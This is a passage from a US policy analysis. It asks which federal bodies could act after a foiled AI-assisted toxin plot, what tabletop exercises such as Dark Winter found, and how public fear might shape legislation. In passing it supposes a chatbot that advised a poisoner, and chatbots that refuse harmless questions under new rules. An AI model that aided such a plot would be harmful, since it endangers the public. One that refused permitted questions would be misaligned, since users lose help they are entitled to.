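The Department of Homeland Security would send warnings to state and local police. Congress gave it a stronger power in 2006, to set security standards for chemical plants, but let that power lapse in July 2023. In 2025 the administration asked Congress to close the department's office for countering weapons of mass destruction and give its work to other units. The department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, lost about a third of its staff that year. Senators want to rebuild it, and their spending proposal of November 2026 would give CISA about $2.68 billion and outlines more than $60 million to fill critical posts, according to MeriTalk.

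The health department also planned cuts, announcing in March 2025 that it would reduce its workforce from 82,000 to 62,000 and move its emergency preparedness office into the CDC. The reorganisation would leave the select agent laws in place, but the department would have fewer people to rewrite the rules after an attack.

### The testers who need an invitation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the main federal body for testing AI models. It is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, which will also verify DNA screening software. The Biden administration set up CAISI as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August 2024 to give it access to their models.

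CAISI cannot require a company to hand over a model, fix one or stop a release. After the arrest, it could ask the company to let CAISI staff ask the current model the tenant's questions, and a company in the middle of a scandal would probably agree. The company could still bargain over what CAISI published.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and let it advise senior officials and AI companies directly. That would give CAISI more staff and influence, but no power to compel companies. The American AI Security Act would make testing compulsory but assign it to the National Security Agency, and the Commerce Department would write the regulations.

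| Body | Main legal basis | What it could require of the AI company |
|---|---|---|
| FBI and Justice Department | Federal criminal law | Records about the suspect |
| Health department and CDC | Public Health Service Act | Nothing, unless the company holds select agents |
| Agriculture Department | Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002 | Nothing, with the same exception |
| Homeland Security | Homeland Security Act of 2002 | Nothing that would apply here |
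| CAISI | Agreements with companies | Only what the company has agreed to |
| Federal Trade Commission | FTC Act | Information, and an end to deceptive practices |
| Congressional committees | Power to investigate | Documents and testimony |

A president could also use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law about industrial supplies, to make AI companies report their safety tests, as President Biden did. This would not require a new statute, although Congress has to renew the Act periodically. A company would have a fair argument in court that the Act does not let the government dictate which questions a chatbot may answer.

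### The White House and the Super Intelligence Force

The president could order any of these agencies to act, but he would have fewer specialists to advise him than his predecessor had. As many as thirty White House staff worked on biosecurity at the end of the Biden administration. After Trump's cuts, at times no official worked solely on biosecurity, according to the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat*, which cites the Post.

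A March workshop discussed how federal biosecurity bodies had stood down, according to a summary published by CGSR (2026), a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. In a report reproduced by The Republic of Agora (2026), a working group calls for a new White House Office of Biopreparedness, inside the National Security Council, with a say over agencies' budgets. By August the administration was reviving some of its biosecurity work because of fears about AI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*.

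On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's work on AI. Its head is Jay Clayton, who became director of national intelligence in August. The Force will reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* lists three other leaders, none of whom runs a health or agriculture agency: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the federal personnel office.

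The Force reports to the president and his chief of staff. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should do about them. If that period began with the announcement, the report is due in early February 2027. The Force will also review how the government learns of breaches, hacks and other incidents, and recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under existing authorities. Cybernews reports these terms, citing the Wall Street Journal's account of the Force's charter.

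The limit to existing authorities could matter a good deal after a plot, because officials could improve hotlines, share information and sign more agreements with companies, but could not create many new duties for developers. The Force also has to recommend what role the government should play, so Clayton could ask for legislation. His statements so far suggest other priorities; he told the Journal that "the risk of not being first is high."

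Clayton's office has also been losing capacity. In August 2025 his predecessor, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that she would cut its staff by more than 40 per cent and move the work of its centre on counterproliferation and biosecurity to other units.

### Who would propose what first

The agency in charge of a crisis plausibly proposes whatever its existing powers allow. In 1996 the CDC already regulated shipments of disease agents between states, and the first rule on dangerous human pathogens covered shipments. In 2026 the White House attached its new policies on risky research and DNA orders to federal grants, because a president can set conditions on grants without Congress.

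Two bills from September 2026 follow the same pattern. One would make Homeland Security, which already protects critical infrastructure, plan how to protect biotechnology as part of it. The other would have CISA secure genetic data, according to National Law Review. Senator Maggie Hassan, the next chair of the Senate's Homeland Security committee, sponsors both. The bills would do more to protect biotechnology firms from hackers than to protect the public from a biological attack.

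Other cases do not fit. Homeland Security had held authority over ammonium nitrate sales for more than 17 years when the Palm Springs bomber struck, and it did not finish its rules afterwards. The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act reacted to the Hugging Face break-in by proposing a power that no agency had. Existing powers seem to be a decent guide to what officials do in the first few days but a poor one to what the first bill proposes.

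What investigators lacked may be a better guide to the first bill. The possession offences of 2001 and the registration requirement of 2002 both filled gaps the FBI had encountered in its own investigations.

In Scenario A, the FBI would have a suspect, adequate charges and the chat logs, but the company would not have warned it. If the logs showed that the company's software had flagged the tenant months before the landlord called, the FBI's obvious request would be a rule requiring AI developers to report such users. Many Republicans would more readily support that request from the FBI than from an AI safety group.

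If the company had noticed nothing, a reporting duty would not have helped. A duty to search conversations would raise the constitutional problem that Congress avoided in the law on child abuse material. The bureau might simply praise the landlord. The case would probably lead to a prosecution, a bulletin to police departments and perhaps a voluntary retest of the model by CAISI.

### Which committees would hear the case

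A bill's wording largely determines which committee gets it, and sponsors draft with that in mind. In the House, the speaker can send one bill to several committees. The Senate normally sends a bill to the single committee with the strongest claim.

| Subject of the bill | House committee | Senate committee |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes and the FBI | Judiciary | Judiciary |
| Select agents and the CDC | Energy and Commerce | Health, Education, Labor and Pensions |
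| Animal and plant agents | Agriculture | Agriculture |
| Homeland Security's powers | Homeland Security | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs |
| NIST and CAISI | Science, Space, and Technology | Commerce, Science, and Transportation |
| Rules on technology companies | Energy and Commerce | Commerce, Science, and Transportation |
| Review by intelligence agencies | Intelligence | Intelligence |

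The House Energy and Commerce Committee has the widest reach. It handles the CDC, one of the bills on DNA orders and most rules on technology companies, so its members could write one bill covering suppliers of germs, DNA and AI models. In the Senate, the health committee would handle germs and the Commerce Committee would handle AI companies. Senators would therefore find it easier to pass separate bills, and the bill on biological agents and laboratories would have fewer opponents.

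An FBI request for a reporting requirement might go to the Judiciary committees, especially if it included a criminal penalty. None of the main bills on frontier models started in those committees, so a reporting requirement could move separately from the disputes over testing and state laws, as long as its sponsors added nothing else to it.

### Dark Winter and its successors

In a tabletop exercise, participants play decision-makers and say what they would do at each stage of an invented crisis. The best-known exercise on biological attack is Dark Winter, which Johns Hopkins University and three other organisations ran at Andrews Air Force Base on 22 and 23 June 2001. Former senator Sam Nunn played the president, and Frank Keating, the governor of Oklahoma, played himself.

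In the scenario, terrorists released smallpox in shopping malls in three states. The players had about 12 million doses of vaccine for the whole country and had to choose whom to vaccinate and whether to restrict travel. After two simulated weeks there were about 16,000 cases and 1,000 deaths, and the vaccine had nearly run out. Nunn and others told Congress about the exercise that summer.

Dark Winter probably deserves some of the credit it often gets for the smallpox provisions of the 2002 Bioterrorism Act, which required the health secretary to stockpile enough vaccine to meet the country's needs. But the government had ordered 40 million new doses in 2000, before the exercise, and Congress wrote the Act after the anthrax letters. Some scientists objected that the organisers had assumed each patient would infect ten others, when historical outbreaks suggested roughly three to six. The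 exercise gave members of Congress a vivid account of a vaccine shortage, and they responded by paying for vaccine. The Act's rules on who may possess dangerous agents came from the Justice Department's 1999 proposals.

Later exercises used the same format. In January 2005, political leaders from Europe, Canada and the United States, including Madeleine Albright and Gro Harlem Brundtland, took part in Atlantic Storm, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. In Clade X, held in May 2018, ten prominent figures played American leaders at a series of National Security Council meetings about a new respiratory virus, according to PreventionWeb. Both exercises came before chatbots, and Johns Hopkins appears not to have published an exercise on an AI-assisted attack.

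Officials can also discover problems in an exercise and do little to fix them. In 2019 the health department led Crimson Contagion, a simulation of an influenza pandemic in which more than 500,000 Americans died. The players were confused about which federal agency was in charge and found that the department lacked money and clear legal powers. When COVID-19 arrived a few months later, most of these problems remained.

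### Exercises with AI in the plot

Three published exercises from 2024 to 2026 deal directly with AI and engineered pathogens.

In Munich in February 2024, FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, ran a simulation for 24 senior leaders. The players worked in pairs, representing governments, international bodies and two fictional coalitions from the drug and AI industries. In the scenario, described in FP Analytics' *Fighting 'Smart' Pandemics* (2024), a new respiratory virus kills a fifth of those it infects. An anarchist group then claims responsibility. It has recruited disgruntled scientists, stolen equipment and materials from a high-security laboratory, and used AI tools.

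The American and European teams responded by calling for stronger laboratory security. The team playing the AI coalition argued that the industry should regulate itself, because punitive rules could stifle life-saving innovation. Afterwards, speaking for themselves, participants called the screening of DNA orders urgent and essential, although the fictional terrorists had stolen their materials.

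A year later, in February 2025, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) gave 14 leaders and experts in Munich a harder scenario. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) describes an extremist group with trained virologists that poses as a biotechnology startup to buy supplies, including synthetic DNA. The group uses biological design tools, which are AI programs trained on biological data, instead of general chatbots. The resulting pandemic causes about 857 million cases and 60 million deaths.

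At the last stage the players became an international commission of inquiry and judged six ways to prevent misuse of these tools.

| Option | Participants' view |
|---|---|
| Limiting powerful tools to approved users | Most promising: moderately to highly effective, and feasible |
| Incentives such as conditions on grants | Supported, especially at national level |
| Screening built into the tools | Useful, but the technology is immature |
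| Codes of conduct | Easy to adopt, but possibly "security theater" |
| Penalties | Sharply divided |
| Controls on training data | Least support, and low feasibility |

None of the participants favoured waiting to see what happened, but they had little interest in new regulatory regimes and thought ordinary rule-making would be too slow. They wanted developers to take the lead, as DNA companies had done with voluntary screening. Two of the 14 participants came from one of those companies, Twist Bioscience, and none came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

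*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, RAND, April 2026) describes a scenario that the research organisation ran ten times with a total of 119 officials, analysts and specialists. In the scenario, a virus made with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to build similar weapons. According to a RAND report on another scenario in the series, the players act as a National Security Council committee that must recommend a response to the president. Participants ranked better disease surveillance and early warning as the greatest need. Their recommendations depended partly on whether they thought it more useful to restrict AI models or to pursue particular threat actors.

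Two related exercises in 2026 covered other subjects. CEPI's *New models of health-defence collaboration* describes one in Malaysia in June, where defence and health leaders met to work out which of their capabilities would help to develop vaccines and treatments quickly. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in Nextgov that in July members of the House rehearsed an AI-enabled attack, though not a biological one, by playing out a Taiwan crisis with Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure.

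### What the organisers recommended

The three main exercises led to 13 headline recommendations, counting FP Analytics' six takeaways, NTI's four recommendations and the three capabilities named in RAND's summary.

| Exercise | Developer rules | Material controls | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP Analytics, 2024 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| NTI, 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| RAND, 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

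The material control is a call for better laboratory standards. The recommendation counted as both is for stronger governance of generative AI, synthetic genetic material and benchtop synthesizers together. The other 11 cover areas such as surveillance, research, vaccines, intelligence and international forums. The count is generous to both kinds of rule, because neither of the two FP Analytics items specifies exactly what the law should require.

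Three of NTI's six options would be developer rules if a law imposed them: limits on access to tools, screening built into the tools, and controls on training data. But none of the four recommendations, which the organisers wrote themselves, would bind a company. The closest is a proposal for national AI safety institutes that would test the industry's own safeguards. Severance and colleagues suggest that such testing might reduce the need for restrictive regulation.

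Expert groups that held no exercise paid more attention to AI models than exercise players did. RAND's *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (2026) describes a January 2026 workshop where 22 specialists worked in small teams to develop safeguards. Another RAND report, released in August, set out nine measures ranging from managing access to dangerous information to disrupting access to materials, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense wants investment in both model safeguards and DNA screening, according to the Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority*. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) divides prevention into four parts, three of which concern AI models, biological data and AI tools for biology. Exercise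 players may have paid less attention to developers because their task was to manage a pandemic.

### How the plot shapes the answer

Players' answers tended to match the scenario. When the fictional terrorists robbed a laboratory, the American and European teams asked for laboratory security. When a virus escaped by accident and spread, players put surveillance first. NTI asked its commission of inquiry about misuse of biological design tools, and all six options it offered were about those tools. If NTI had also offered compulsory DNA screening, the two participants from a DNA company might well have supported it.

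Organisers also build the scale of the disaster into the model. NTI's designers chose a rate of severe illness of 10 per cent for the scenario. They assumed that each patient would at first infect 2.4 others, and that distancing and masks would cut this by 40 per cent:

2.4 × 0.6 = 1.44

Because the result is above 1, the outbreak keeps growing until immunity or a vaccine stops it. The estimate of 60 million deaths follows from these assumptions and does not measure how likely such an attack is.

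The organisers' own projects can appear in the findings. NTI recommends support for a global platform on AI and biology and names a forum that it set up. CEPI promotes a plan to develop vaccines within 100 days, and a 100-day timeline came up in the simulation it co-organised. These may be good ideas, but the exercises are not independent evidence for them.

Tabletop exercises are better at finding gaps than at predicting laws. Crimson Contagion correctly showed that nobody knew who was in charge. RAND's ten runs of the same scenario could show which disagreements recur when the players change. But no player has to face voters, answer a company's lobbyists or win 60 votes in the Senate, and the experts who attend the exercises in Munich already care about biosecurity.

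In all three scenarios a pandemic is under way, so none resembles Scenario A. An exercise on a foiled plot would need people to play committee chairs, the FBI director and the AI company's lawyers. Organisers could run it twice, changing only whether the company had flagged the plotter, and compare the bills the players wrote.

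## Whether biological threats frighten the public more

Voters' fear could also affect how Congress responds to an attack. People who work on biosecurity often assume that a biological attack would frighten the public more than a bombing that killed as many people, and would therefore bring stricter laws. Research on how people judge risks gives fairly good reason to expect more fear, but there is much less reason to think that the fear would lead to rules on AI developers.

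### Dread and unfamiliarity

The psychologist Paul Slovic wrote the best-known summary of this research, *Perception of risk* (1987). His group used the psychometric method, in which people rate many hazards for riskiness and then for qualities such as whether the people exposed chose the risk.

In *Rating the Risks* (1979), Slovic and two colleagues reported how students, members of the League of Women Voters, members of a business and service club, and experts rated the risk of 30 activities and technologies. The experts' ratings closely followed annual deaths from each hazard, while the other groups' ratings followed them only moderately. The students and the League's members rated nuclear power the riskiest of all, partly because they had the worst case in mind. Almost 40 per cent of respondents expected it to kill more than 10,000 people in a disastrous year. A government study had estimated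 that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, not counting later cancers.

The researchers also collected ratings of nine qualities, many of which rose and fell together. They used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying scales behind many related ratings, and found that two were enough. Slovic's 1987 article describes a similar pair for 81 hazards.

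- **Dread.** A hazard scores high if people feel they cannot control it, if it could kill many people at once, and if the thought of it horrifies them.
- **Unfamiliarity.** A hazard scores high if it is new, if nobody can see it, if its effects take time to appear, and if scientists do not understand it well.

Dread mattered more, and the higher a hazard scored on it, the more people wanted strict regulation. But these patterns are in group averages, which hide a lot of disagreement. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argued that qualities such as dread explain only about a fifth of the variation between individual answers.

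A contagious disease should score high on both scales. The germ is invisible, which Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception* lists as something that makes a risk more frightening. Infected people can feel well for days, and someone may catch the disease from their own child. An altered germ would also be new. This is an inference, since Slovic's group mostly studied technologies, products and activities. It also does not hold for every biological weapon. Anthrax hardly ever spreads between people and ricin does not, so the toxin plot in Scenario A would probably frighten people less than Scenario B, where the customer wanted DNA from a dangerous pathogen.

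Research on disgust also suggests that contamination frightens people out of proportion to the danger. In the 1980s Paul Rozin and his colleagues found that people no longer wanted a glass of juice after an experimenter dipped a dead, sterilised cockroach in it. The evidence that disgust changes opinions is weaker. In 2015 Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin pooled about 50 experiments and found that disgusted people made only slightly harsher moral judgements. Even that small effect may disappear after accounting for unpublished results.

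A near-miss can also cause alarm. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) tried to explain why events that experts consider minor sometimes cause strong public concern. Slovic's example of such an event was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. It killed nobody, but people took it as a warning of worse to come, and regulators tightened the rules for the whole industry. A foiled AI-assisted plot could have a similar effect, but it might be less clear which industry to regulate, because the plot would involve a germ or toxin and its source as well as a chatbot.

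### What people did in 2001

The anthrax letters are the best evidence of how Americans react to a biological attack. Fear reached states where nobody had caught the disease. Dworkin, Ma and Golash (2003) report in *Fear of Bioterrorism and Implications for Public Health Preparedness* that Illinois's public health department received 1,496 environmental samples, all of which tested negative. Belongia, Kieke and colleagues (2005) found in *Demand for Prophylaxis after Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax Cases, 2001* that patients in Minnesota and Wisconsin raised their worries with their doctors, most of whom did not dispense antibiotics.

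News outlets reported growing demand for the antibiotic ciprofloxacin even though officials had urged people not to build up private supplies, according to *Patients' request for and emergency physicians' prescription of antimicrobial prophylaxis for anthrax*. These reports may have exaggerated the demand. In a Harvard survey that autumn, more than half of Americans had taken some precaution, such as handling their post more carefully, but only about one in 20 had obtained antibiotics.

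Some people with good reason to worry about anthrax worried too little. Officials recommended antibiotics for workers at a Connecticut mail centre after a woman in the area developed inhalational anthrax. Williams, Noviello and colleagues (2002), in *Anthrax Postexposure Prophylaxis in Postal Workers, Connecticut, 2001*, sent questionnaires to 100 of the workers. Ninety-four had obtained the drugs and 68 had started taking them, but 21 of those had already stopped. Some had side effects, and others doubted that they had been exposed, because the first tests of the building found no anthrax, although later tests did.

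Americans' worry about terrorism fell quickly in late 2001. In early October about 59 per cent told Gallup that they worried that they or a relative would become a victim, and by late November about 35 per cent did. The question covered terrorism of every kind, so it did not measure worry about anthrax specifically. Congress made unjustified possession of biological agents a crime while worry was still fairly high, but the larger Bioterrorism Act became law in June 2002, after much of that worry had subsided. Fear may help start a bill, but the bill can still become law after the fear has faded.

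### After COVID-19

COVID-19 left people tired of emergency measures and less willing to trust the officials behind them. Congress gave health officials more money and power after the anthrax letters, but by September 2021, legislators in at least 26 states had passed laws limiting public health powers, according to a count by Kaiser Health News. Pew found that the share of Americans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell from 87 per cent in April 2020 to 73 per cent in autumn 2023, and had recovered only slightly a year later.

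The psychometric account does not easily explain this, because COVID-19 was new, invisible and deadly, and should have produced a lasting demand for strict rules. A likely reason is that the rules of 2020 restricted the public by closing schools and businesses, whereas the anthrax rules restricted only a few hundred laboratories. By this reasoning, voters would easily accept rules on AI developers, since most would notice no inconvenience unless their chatbot began refusing harmless questions. They would accept rules on laboratories and DNA suppliers just as easily.

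### Polls on AI and biological weapons

Pollsters have asked Americans about many possible harms from AI but have seldom listed biological weapons separately. Their questions also differ, so the percentages are not directly comparable. Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025) reports the share of people in an August 2025 survey who said a possible effect of AI concerned them. In a survey for Anthropic (2026), YouGov showed people 20 harms and counted those who were at least somewhat worried about each. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports the share who saw a "high risk" of each outcome. The campaign group Demand Progress did name biological weapons in its *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), which asked whether AI could soon be dangerous, for instance by "developing biological, chemical, radioactive and/or nuclear weapons or blackmailing users".

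In the table, a dash means that the published account gives no figure.

| Poll | Sample | Job loss | Deepfakes, misinformation | Cyberattacks | Loss of control | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, August 2025 | 4,446 adults | 71% | 77% (political chaos) | – | – | – |
| Demand Progress, September 2025 | 2,000 adults | – | – | – | – | 63%, combined with other weapons and blackmail |
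| Anthropic, November–December 2025 | 51,993 people aged 16 and over | 64% | 52% | – | Under 50% (AI "going rogue") | Under 50% (terrorism) |
| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | US adults | 65% | – | 73% | 33% (human extinction) | – |

The 63 per cent in the Demand Progress poll cannot be compared with the figures for job loss, because the question bundled several threats and someone thinking only of blackmail could have said yes. It also asked what AI could do, and people can think something is possible without worrying about it. AIPI (2026), a pollster that favours AI regulation, similarly bundled threats when it asked likely voters about government tests of whether new models could help with cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks.

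Terrorism, the closest item to a biological attack on Anthropic's list, worried more people than AI "going rogue" but fewer than job loss. In a September 2026 YouGov survey of 2,051 adults for CBS, most worried that AI models would harm people on their own, and even more worried that people would use them to harm others, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). GZERO Media (2026) reported that misuse by bad actors, job losses and loss of control were among the most common fears in a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Americans and Canadians were the most pessimistic about AI in general.

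Specialists rank weapons higher than the public does. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose their three main concerns from a list of 24, and the combined category of weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 per cent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that national security professionals ranked misuse of AI, such as for biological or cyber weapons, as the most important threat. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), AI-made pathogens are the greatest private fear of AI company leaders.

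The public tends to connect AI and biology with medicine. In Anthropic's survey, 48 per cent of respondents put curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI. *Survey reveals chasm between public and expert views of AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses a poll in which people expected AI to improve biosecurity, and suggests that they may have been thinking of help with the next COVID-19 rather than of engineered germs. If so, people who rarely mention AI bioweapons may not have thought about them, and an attack would change that quickly.

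Biological attacks are not the public's top security worry either. In a poll reported by the conservative news site the Daily Signal, 37 per cent were concerned about terrorism, 35 per cent about the spread of nuclear weapons, 34 per cent about cyberattacks on infrastructure and 29 per cent about bioterrorism (The Daily Signal's *Less Than 1 in 10 Say the US Is Fully Prepared*). The gaps are small, but if people especially feared germs, bioterrorism would have ranked higher.

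### From fear to a rule

In Slovic's work, the more people dread something, the more strictly they want it regulated. With nuclear power, the thing people dreaded was also the industry being regulated. In an AI-assisted attack, people would dread the germ more than the chatbot. Chatbots are also becoming familiar, and people who use AI a lot worry about it less, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). Anthropic found that 54 per cent of those who use AI at work every day worried about job loss, compared with 70 per cent of those who never use it, though early adopters may have been less anxious to begin with. Slovic's work therefore gives slightly more reason to expect controls on biological materials than rules on AI developers.

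Frightened people may also want measures other than regulation, such as the vaccines and medicines that Congress paid for after the anthrax letters. Only 14 per cent in the Daily Signal's poll thought the national stockpile of medicines was adequate, and 88 per cent favoured an upgrade. People might also blame someone abroad. In 2025 nearly nine in ten Americans told Gallup that foreign governments were at least somewhat likely to use AI to attack the United States within 20 years, according to Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025). If the plotter had a foreign handler, as police allege in the Gujarat ricin case, many voters would probably care more about the handler than about the company that made the chatbot.

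However, the public already distrusts AI companies, so few people would defend one whose chatbot had advised a poisoner. Only 15 per cent of respondents to Anthropic's survey trusted the companies to make decisions about AI, and 47 per cent put legal liability for harm among their top three ways to ensure that AI benefits humanity, more than chose any other answer. In another poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Daily Sabah's *Americans across party lines want AI kept under human control*.

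But this support existed before any attack, and Congress has still not passed a law on frontier models. Voters may not treat the issue as a priority, and worry is a poor guide to whether they do. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, 27 per cent thought that AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 6 per cent named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, which leaves about 2 per cent who did both. So about 7 per cent of those who thought extinction likely treated AI as a top issue, hardly more than among voters in general.

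Jain's poll came before that summer's AI incidents and the November elections, and no pollster has been able to question people after an AI-assisted biological attack. An attack that killed constituents would surely make AI a higher priority for voters for a while. If worry then faded as fast as it did in 2001, sponsors of rules on AI developers would have about two months to get a bill moving. The House and Senate moved their bioterrorism bills that quickly in 2001.
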